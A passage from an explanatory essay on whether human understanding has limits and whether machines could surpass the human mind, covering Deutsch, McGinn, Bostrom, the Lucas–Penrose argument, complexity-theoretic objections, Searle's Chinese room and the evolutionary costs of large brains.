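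Goldfeder and colleagues make a separate argument about limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, so they doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would be the best at either. They acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help. Even where the argument holds, it concerns how well a mind performs, not what it can understand. The scientists who built AlphaFold could not predict a protein's shape in their heads, but they understood the problem well enough to build a program that could.

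### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, goes further than Hassabis. He believes that people can understand anything that any mind can, and he calls them universal explainers. His argument has three premises:

1. Thinking is computation, and the brain can carry out any computation, apart from limits of speed and memory.
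2. To understand something is to create an explanation of it, and every thinking being does this in basically the same way.
3. People can add speed and memory from outside the brain.

If all this is true, no mind could understand something that people in principle cannot. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch uses this conclusion to argue against the fear that people will be to AGIs as insects are to people. By AGI he means a machine that creates its own explanations, and he thought then that no existing system did.

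A system is computationally universal if it can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. In 1936 Turing described simple imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other, given a description of that machine on its tape. A universal machine can have a simple table. In 1962 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky designed one with seven internal states and four symbols, so its rules fit into a table of 28 entries, each giving the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

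A patient ten-year-old with a pencil could follow Minsky's table and, with enough paper and time, run any program, including the most advanced AI. Turing based his machines on a person doing calculations on paper. A brain without paper is not strictly universal because its memory is finite, but the same is true of every computer anyone could build. On this point, Hassabis and Deutsch have a better case than Goldfeder and colleagues allow.

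The premise about explanation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Like Popper, Deutsch thinks people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Even a child who copies an adult making a fire has to guess what each action is for. According to Deutsch, adjusting existing ideas to fit new data can never produce a new one. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he adds that thinking is mainly choosing what to care about, so nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software.

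David Deutsch disputes the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his reply from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help, just as pencil and paper always have. People have had external memory since they invented writing, and he expects that whatever technology makes machines think faster will also speed up human thought. If we are supposed to lack something else, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

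That comparison is unfair to Rees. A person who says that humans will never understand some law of nature can still believe that it has an explanation, which another kind of mind might grasp.

Deutsch gives a better answer in Patel, *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. If understanding some idea required special brain tissue that people lack, that tissue could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that calculated the right signals and released the right chemicals could do the same job, and a person fitted with it would understand the idea.

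This shows only that a modified person could understand it. Any phone is also a universal computer, but it can't explain anything unless someone installs a program that can. To get from "people can run any program" to "people can explain anything", Deutsch has to show that the program already in human brains can produce every explanation.

Deutsch tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, despite its smaller memory, if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. Without those changes, apes don't understand quantum theory. This raises the possibility that people, too, have adequate hardware but the wrong program for understanding what some other mind understands. Deutsch answers that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and that people have it and apes don't.

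### Do all people have the same potential?

Patel, who also rejects Deutsch's view in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, doubts that the ability is all or nothing. He describes a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, without having seen another animal do it. The cat seems to have had a small idea of its own. Deutsch attributes its success to elaborate inherited programs for getting through undergrowth and jumping onto branches. He points out that no cat can tell a story, although telling one takes less complicated programming than chasing a rabbit through a wood.

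Patel also asks about differences between people. He says that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and that people at this level cannot add up a bank deposit slip. He asks how people who can't do that could ever come up with the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch replies that a problem affecting so many people can't be a defect in their brains. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. When Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who grew up without the habits of a scientific culture would have to learn much more than a language, but Deutsch sees nothing in the brain that would prevent them.

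The survey supports him more than Patel's description suggests. The researchers who ran it in 1992 reported that many people at the lowest level could total a deposit slip. About a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants, who may still have been learning English.

Deutsch has more trouble answering Patel's evidence about twins. Patel says the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, nearly as high as if one person had taken the test twice. If culture and motivation explained differences in ability, twins in different homes should differ more. Deutsch suggests that adults might respond, without realising it, to some unknown trait that identical twins share, and that this treatment might affect the children's IQ. His example is how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half.

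This is possible, but it is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls an explanation bad if its details could easily be changed to fit any result, and an unknown trait with an unknown effect at an arbitrary age fits almost any result. Inherited differences in the brain explain Patel's figures more simply.

Still, the twin evidence shows only that people differ in how well they do on tests, which could reflect how fast they learn. Someone who takes ten times as long as another person to learn things can still learn algebra, but may run out of time to learn quantum computing. Deutsch could call this a limit of speed, but a notebook or a fast computer probably wouldn't remove it, because the slow part is the learning.

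### Following instructions and understanding

Suppose the ten-year-old with the pencil runs a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion adjustable connections needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation a second, this would take her more than 6,000 years. She would have carried out every step without knowing what the text was about or even what language it was in.

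Mathematicians know the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone can check that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it and still have no idea why the theorem is true. She couldn't adapt the proof to a different theorem or notice that a simpler proof would work.

Deutsch agrees that following instructions isn't understanding. He has little respect for programs that do only that, and he defines thinking as creating explanations. He would say that the child with the pencil has not tried to explain anything. He would add that his argument is about programs that a brain could run as its own thoughts.

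But people can't install programs in their brains as they do on a phone. They have to learn new ways of thinking, and they can learn only what their present way of thinking allows them to reach. The dispute is about whether they can reach every explanation this way. Surgeons might one day rewire a person's neurons directly, as Deutsch imagines someone doing to an ape, but it would be odd to credit the original brain with the result.

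Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, by which a notebook can be part of someone's memory, does not help Deutsch much here. Otto, the man in their example, looks things up in his notebook and then thinks about them. The child's notebook would contain the whole of another mind, and she would act as its processor. If anything understood the text, it would be the combination of the child, the rules and the paper, since the child herself could not summarise the text for a friend.

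### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks at least one problem, the mind–body problem, is probably permanently beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and humans can grasp some things that monkeys can't. McGinn regards human minds as biological products like any others, so he expects them to be closed to some things too.

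McGinn's example is the connection between the brain and consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain gives rise to conscious experience, and he argues that people have no way of forming a concept of it:

- By introspection we learn about our experiences, but not about the brain.
- With our senses and instruments we learn about the brain as an object in space, but we never observe experience there.
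- We can't infer the property from our observations of the brain either, because physical causes are enough to explain everything that we observe there.

McGinn does not think the property connecting brain and experience is miraculous. A mind that forms concepts differently might find the connection ordinary.

Patel raised problems of this kind in the interview and asked what could prove Deutsch wrong. Deutsch admitted that no experiment could, but he argues that people who call a problem insoluble usually offer a bad explanation, since they could say the same of any problem. He compares them to someone who claims that a robot has just replaced Patel and will behave exactly like him for the next few minutes. To show that something is impossible, we need an argument for why it is.

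Logicians have proved that no fixed method can settle every mathematical question. Deutsch doesn't think this limits our understanding of nature. If a law of physics included a function that nobody could calculate, physicists could still name it and study its properties, although they couldn't make all the predictions they wanted.

Deutsch's reply works well against a bare suggestion that some things may be beyond us, but less well against McGinn, who offers an argument. The weak point in that argument is his account of inference. Physicists have often introduced concepts for things nobody can observe directly, such as curved space-time and the quantum state. If they arrived at these by guessing, as Deutsch believes, someone might also guess a concept that connects the brain with experience. McGinn would say that physicists extended concepts they already had from perception, and that no such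 extension will explain consciousness. Neither has shown which concepts humans can arrive at by guessing.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, whereas people do seem to understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens the comparison, but people can understand a question and still be unable to answer it. LeCun's unimaginable problems would match the monkey's situation more closely, but nobody can give an example of a problem that people can't imagine.

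### Can a difference in speed or memory become a difference in kind?

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book on the subject. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general areas. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, roughly as people think better than other animals.

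Deutsch can accept speed and collective superintelligence. His argument, if it works, rules out only a quality superintelligence whose thoughts people could never follow. Human intelligence would still not be a ceiling, because a mind with human abilities that ran a million times faster would achieve far more complex goals. Bostrom calculates that such a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

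A person given a thousand years could in theory produce the same work, so Deutsch wouldn't call this a difference in kind, but nobody lives that long. Several generations can share a long task, though each newcomer has to learn what earlier ones discovered before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that the age at which American inventors made their first invention had been rising by about 0.6 years per decade. If a subject took a century to learn, no one would ever understand it, even if each step were easy.

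Too little memory can make a task impossible, even with unlimited time. Suppose a device reads one string of n binary digits and then another, and must report whether they are identical. If it can store only k digits, it can be in at most 2ᵏ states after reading the first string, but there are 2ⁿ possible strings. When n is larger than k, at least two strings must leave the device in the same state. It can no longer tell those strings apart, so it will sometimes be wrong, however fast it runs.

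A notebook solves this problem completely, as Deutsch would expect, because the device can write down the first string and compare it with the second, one digit at a time. Explanations may be harder to handle this way. As Towell points out, a person still has to relate the contents of a notebook a few at a time, and some ideas may depend on seeing many connections at once. People partly overcome this limit by inventing concepts that combine many details into one item, much as a chess master sees eight pieces as a single familiar formation. Nobody knows whether every idea can be compressed enough for a person to hold in mind.

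Collective intelligence has a similar limitation. No single engineer understands every part of a 747, but thousands could design one because the work can be divided. If an insight depends on one mind holding all the facts at once, adding more minds doesn't help unless someone can first reduce the facts to a manageable number.

Deutsch hopes to close the gap by connecting people to faster hardware. How much this could help depends on how much of the thinking stays in the brain. Suppose that the brain has to do a share f of the work at its normal speed, and machines do the rest s times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

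1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If the brain does 10 per cent of the work, the overall speedup can never exceed a factor of ten, however fast the machines are. To keep up with a mind a million times as fast, a person would have to do less than a millionth of the work with her own brain. Yampolskiy concludes that the human would become a useless bottleneck in any such merger. Deutsch could answer that engineers might also replace the slow parts of the brain, but very little of the original brain would then be left.

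Bostrom also offers a way to combine Deutsch's optimism with the possibility of greater minds. He distinguishes an intelligence's direct reach, which is what it can achieve by itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can achieve by first building something more capable. He thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. If people can build any of them, human intelligence has the same indirect reach too, although its direct reach is much smaller.

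But building a mind that understands something is not the same as understanding it. Deutsch's position would look much weaker if a machine kept making correct predictions from a theory that no team of people could learn, however long it taught them, although he could still say that they needed more time.

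## Are there reasons why machines could never match the human mind?

Deutsch assumes that thinking is computation. If he is right, some program could do everything a human mind does, and engineers only need to find it. Critics have argued that mathematicians do something no program can, that engineers could never find the right program in a reasonable time, that a program could never understand anything, and that intelligence needs a living body. If any of these arguments worked, machines might never surpass the brain, though other kinds of mind still might.

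### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated so exactly that a computer could check every step. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel numbered the sentences and proofs of such a system, which turned claims about what the system can prove into claims about numbers. He could then construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

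Suppose a system strong enough for basic arithmetic proved G. G would then be false, and the system could also prove it false by checking the proof of G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means G is true. Gödel's second theorem adds that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. It has four steps:

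1. If a mathematician's mind works like a computer program, the sentences of arithmetic that she can establish are the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. F is consistent, because her reasoning is sound.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.

She can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step. Since F could be any program, no program matches her mind.

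Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it, usually at the fourth step. Gödel's proof establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is a complete description of her own mathematical ability, and it might be too complicated for her to examine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed this out in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. She may feel sure that her reasoning is consistent, but she could be wrong. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were truths of logic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

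Lucas replied that people withdraw a claim when they find that it leads to a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system would go on to prove every statement. Standard formal systems do behave this way, but a programmer can write a program that withdraws claims that lead to contradictions. Such a program sometimes makes mistakes, so its outputs are not the theorems of a consistent system, and the second step of the argument fails.

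People also face limits of the same kind. In 1962, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody would conclude that they all have more powerful minds than Lucas.

*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how ideas about computing rose and fell, quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound calculation procedure". This wording allows for a procedure that is sound but cannot be known to be sound, or one that is only mostly sound. Penrose thought natural selection very unlikely to have produced the first kind, because our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. But evolution could have produced a general ability to reason, with mathematics as a by-product and occasional errors.

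Gödel himself did not think his theorem settled the matter. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but if the second is true, people are limited in the same way as machines.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that training cannot free a language model from incompleteness, because each adjustment to the model's connections produces a new finite system with its own undecidable sentence. If this is correct, it would also apply to a brain that learns, unless we assume that the brain is not a finite computing system. *Learning in brain and machine* takes the Lucas–Penrose argument to show that the mind is not a formal logical system, and criticises AI researchers for modelling it as one. This criticism applies better to early AI, which often reasoned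 from explicit axioms, than to language models, which guess and contradict themselves much as people do.

GPT-6 Astra has settled open conjectures in Lean, a formal system with its own Gödel sentence G. Penrose's argument did not rule this out, since nearly all published proofs would also fit into a formal system. A kind of problem that people regularly solve but no program can would support his argument, but nobody has found one. Even if Penrose is right that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate, engineers might still build a device that uses the same physics.

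### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is computation but argue that engineers still cannot reproduce it by machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people respond to situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a suitable program exists.

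Each situation, s, is a string of n binary digits, so a larger n allows more complicated situations. B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

probability that A's behaviour is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the program's chance of seeming human if it picks a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose n is 100 and people might show four of 16 possible behaviours. Random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 25.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

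Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and claim to prove that it is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this task is intractable, given assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

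Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. By checking whether it beat chance, she could tell whether the labels were predictable. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in casual use but fails under careful testing. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling one mental ability at a time, because putting the parts together would be intractable.

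The main published objection to the proof is in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which later appeared in the same journal. Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof uses it on labelled strings that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those strings, just as children can learn any human language but may not be able to break every code.

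Guerzhoy agrees that the proof works if AI-by-Learning instead requires a method that works on every pattern a fast program could generate. In that case, the proof shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary pattern. People's chess moves, for instance, have to follow the rules of chess.

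Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level is intractable.

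A class of problems can be hard even when individual problems in it are not, as Sudoku illustrates. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve Sudoku quickly on grids of every size, but people routinely solve the small grids printed in newspapers. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that complexity theory mainly describes how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit, so it has little practical bearing on what machines or people can do.

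Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour does include the hard patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and use paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, the pattern may become easy to learn. If the data leave it out, the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret, random key used only once.

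A successful proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to expect some patterns over others. Children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience, so at least one kind of learner can manage human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children are born with much of the solution. But then engineers might also find a good starting point, and the theorem doesn't show that doing so is intractable.

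Guerzhoy (2026) points out in the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do this in a reasonable time, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or we exist by an astronomically unlikely accident. This is a strong reply to the claim that no process could feasibly produce minds. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, and evolution did not learn from such examples.

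Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have proved that engineers can build a human-like machine.

Even a flawless proof would not rule out machines that are very capable but not human-like. AI-by-Learning counts a behaviour as correct only if a person might show it, so a valid proof that no person would ever find would count as incorrect. AlphaZero trained without any examples of human play, so it was never an attempt to solve this problem.

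Language models already choose plausible continuations of human text far more often than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about what happens as n grows, and van Rooij and colleagues expect errors to appear under stricter tests. But for the same reason, the theorem does not show that human-level AI is decades away. Showing that would require knowing how hard human behaviour is to learn at the level of complexity people face. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), from a blog on complexity theory, observes that AI and other advances in computing have brought most of the benefits people expected from a fast solution to all such hard problems, while secret codes remain unbroken. People design codes to be hard to break, and there is no reason to expect the same difficulty in conversation or office work.

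### Can machines cope with an open-ended world?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible for a different reason. They regard people, and the processes that produce intelligence, as complex systems whose behaviour no model of ours can capture. They also say that the world people live in is "non-ergodic", which means roughly that even a very long record of the past may not show what will happen next. For example, a record of past wars is a much poorer guide to the next war than a long record of dice throws is to the next thousand throws.

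This seems right about wars, but people can't model them accurately either. A general acts on partial information and revises the plan when it fails. To match her, a machine would have to do this as well as she does, which doesn't require an exact model of the war or of her brain. Landgrebe and Smith also reject Deutsch's view that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. If Deutsch is right, a brain could be simulated, but AI doesn't depend on that. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without simulating his brain.

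Skeptics are right to distrust benchmarks, since developers train models on material that may include the answers, and some tests contain mistakes. But these problems can't explain how AI proved conjectures that were still open. AI's failures in long office tasks fit the skeptics' view better. On the other hand, Waymo's cars have driven millions of miles in city traffic, an open-ended environment full of other people.

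*A third transition in science?* reaches a similar conclusion from how living things find new uses for what is around them. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or prop open a door, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance. The article argues that organisms therefore cannot be universal Turing machines and that general AI is impossible, though it says that probably nobody could prove this formally. But a program doesn't need a complete list of uses to find a new one. GPT-6 Astra had to discover what its actions did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and it usually succeeded. Those games are much simpler than everyday settings such as a kitchen, so this success refutes only the strongest version of the claim.

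### The Chinese room

A person can follow a program's instructions by hand, like the ten-year-old with the pencil, without gaining any understanding. The philosopher John Searle built his best-known argument on this in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and a supply of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules, identifying characters only by their shapes, and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.

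Searle still doesn't understand a word, and he argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He later argued more generally that programs work only with the form of symbols (syntax), while minds have thoughts that are about things (semantics). He concluded that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, because syntax alone is not enough for semantics.

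The usual reply is that the whole system might understand even if the person in it doesn't, as with the child and her paper. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, so a system can have an ability that its parts lack. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outside the room. He would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain a second thinker whose understanding he could not access. That idea is strange, but the scenario is already strange because it requires a person to memorise a program with billions of parts.

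Another reply is that a robot running the program could use a camera to connect the character for "tree" with trees. Searle said the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and he wouldn't know they came from a camera.

Searle argued that a program simulating understanding doesn't understand, just as a program simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. The main dispute is whether understanding is more like a storm or more like addition, and the thought experiment doesn't settle it.

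The argument cannot establish a limit on performance because it assumes perfect performance. If the man in the room can answer every question about medicine as well as a doctor, patients could benefit whether or not anything in the room understands medicine. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to achieve complex goals, the room could even be more intelligent than the people outside. Searle himself considered the brain a biological machine and accepted that an artificial one with the same causal powers would have a mind.

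For the same reason, no test score could prove Searle wrong. Research into how models work is more relevant to his picture of the rule book. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model built up an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, its next moves changed to suit the altered position. The program had learned something about what the symbols stood for, because it kept track of the position that produced them. Searle would still call this syntax, but it is harder to describe as shuffling meaningless shapes.

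In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and predicted that it would fail at some tasks. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never seen a stick. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots handle such requests easily, though many of them have also learned from pictures. Guerzhoy separates the claim about meaning from Bender and Koller's other claim, that such a system cannot learn how the world works. Better answers are evidence against the second claim but not the first.

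### Bodies and lived experience

Many critics of AI think human intelligence depends on experiences that Searle's robot lacked despite its camera, such as hunger, pain and childhood. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, gives a detailed version of this view. It objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines, because in AI the word refers to performing tasks, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions and relationships.

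The note takes from Thomas Aquinas a distinction between two ways the mind works. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which reasoning depends on. People use both, and because body and soul form a single nature in them, the mind does not normally gain knowledge without the body. They also learn through other people and from events such as an illness or a reconciliation. Machines learn from data, including records of people's experiences, and the Vatican considers this fundamentally different from growing up.

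There is secular evidence that feelings contribute to good judgement. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. He still did well on intelligence tests but felt little emotion, and he could no longer manage his work or his money. Damasio concluded that people rely on feelings to choose between options. But Elliot had lost part of the system that human brains use to make choices, and a machine might rank its options in another way.

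The argument also assumes that records of experience cannot replace the experience itself, but for some kinds of knowledge they can. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that people blind from birth understood verbs such as "peek" and "stare" much as sighted people did, although they must have learned these meanings largely from conversation. A mind can therefore know a good deal about a kind of experience it has never had. Text alone may still not be enough, because the blind participants could draw on their other senses, which a language model lacks.

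It is less plausible that anyone could learn from reports what seeing is like. The Vatican similarly thinks that AI can imitate empathy but cannot experience it. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to rate replies to 195 medical questions posted online. The raters considered 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, against 5 per cent of the doctors'. This is consistent with the Vatican's view, since a machine can write a kind reply without feeling anything. But it suggests that a reply need not be worse because its writer feels nothing, although patients may care whether the kindness was meant.

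Robots' difficulty with housework fits the view that bodily experience is important, but they may only need better hardware and more training data. Some claims in the Vatican's note are about present technology, such as that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. But even if a robot learned to run a household well, the Vatican could still deny that it had human intelligence, on the grounds that it lacked a soul and a life of its own. No improvement in performance would answer that objection, which depends on a religious view of the person that many readers will not share.

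The note accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill at producing text and images, and it denies that a person's worth depends on such abilities. It also describes human intelligence as a reflection of God's, so it does not treat the human mind as the highest intelligence.

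## What shaped the human brain, and what other designs are there?

Natural selection preserved whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, which did not always mean greater intelligence. A larger brain needed more food, made birth more dangerous and lengthened childhood. Some limits on human thought may therefore exist because of these drawbacks. A mind with a different history might not have the same limits.

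### The costs of a larger brain

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out that the brain makes up only 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Kucherov and colleagues put its power at about 20 watts, or roughly 410 kilocalories a day. Doubling the brain would require about that much more energy, which an office worker could get from a sandwich but which would have been a serious burden for a forager to find. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated that a primate with our body and our number of neurons would have to eat for more than nine hours a day on a raw diet. They think that cooking, which makes food easier to digest, allowed our ancestors to escape this limit.

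The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. It accounts for about 60 per cent of a newborn's energy use, and Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found in 2014 that its share of resting energy peaks at around the age of five, when the rest of the body grows most slowly. Children with larger brains would need even more food at an age when they can't find much for themselves.

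The baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Anthropologists long believed that a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient, but in 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues found that women with wider hips did not use more energy to walk. Others propose that birth happens when the mother can no longer supply enough energy for the growing baby. Whatever the reason, a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. The remaining growth makes childhood long, which was dangerous when roughly four in ten children died before they were fifteen.

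Larger brains also need disproportionately more wiring. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, it would have eight times the volume and, at the same density, eight times as many neurons. If the same share of them sent fibres from one side to the other, there would be eight times as many fibres, each twice as long. They would fill 16 times the space in a brain only eight times as large.

Signals would also take twice as long to cross the doubled brain. In 1994, James Ringo and colleagues estimated that a typical insulated fibre already needs more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal between the two temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Signal speed is roughly proportional to fibre diameter, so the doubled brain would need fibres twice as thick to restore the original delay. Those fibres would fill 64 times the original space. Larger brains avoid this by connecting a smaller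 share of their neurons over long distances. Ringo and colleagues suggested that this is one reason the left and right halves of the human brain specialise in different tasks.

Evolution also had to build new abilities from existing parts. Korteling and colleagues estimate that abstract reasoning is less than 100,000 years old and depends on circuits that evolved for finding food, fighting and mating. In the eye, neighbouring cells inhibit each other, which sharpens edges. Korteling and colleagues think similar mechanisms distort judgements that need exact weighing, and so help cause biases such as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. This link from cells to biases is speculative.

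Even without these costs, size alone might not help much. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 11 per cent. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled a larger set of studies and found a correlation of 0.24, which gives about 6 per cent.

### Why evolution didn't make people more intelligent

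People sometimes argue that if greater intelligence were possible and useful, evolution would already have produced it. Bostrom and Sandberg turn this argument into a test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, for proposed improvements to human beings. Anyone who proposes a change should be able to answer "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They describe three kinds of good answer.

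The trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. A treatment that slightly increased brain growth before birth might have killed mothers in the past but could be safe today. The demands on the brain have changed as well. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten. They did need to notice a predator while busy with something else, so a brain that suited them may be too easily distracted for office work.

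Another answer is that people value things that don't help them leave descendants. Someone might want to be better at mathematics for its beauty, even if it didn't lead to more children. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if evolution could easily have improved an ability and did not, the improvement probably had some drawback. Unless we can identify the drawback, it could be a serious illness that nobody has anticipated.

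Evolution also faces restrictions that engineers don't. Living cells cannot make a silicon chip, so no animal can grow one. Evolution can also get stuck where every small change is harmful even though a large one would help. The human appendix may be an example. A smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so natural selection may be unable to eliminate it gradually, but a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

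Natural selection is also slow. Suppose that a genetic variant increases the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, and that one in 10,000 copies of the gene carries it. In the simplest model, the ratio of new copies to old ones grows by a factor of about 1 + s each generation, so the variant reaches half of all copies after about

ln(10,000) / s ≈ 9.2 / s

generations. With an advantage of 10 per cent, this takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, which is most of the time that our species has existed. A variant that helps only people who inherit two copies would take far longer, and chance eliminates most rare variants before they can spread.

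The challenge is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a pill that makes people cleverer without drawbacks. It is weak evidence that human intelligence has reached a biological limit, because each of the three answers explains how people could be less intelligent than biology allows. It is even weaker evidence of a limit for machines, because they don't have to be born or find their own food.

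### Trade-offs within the mind

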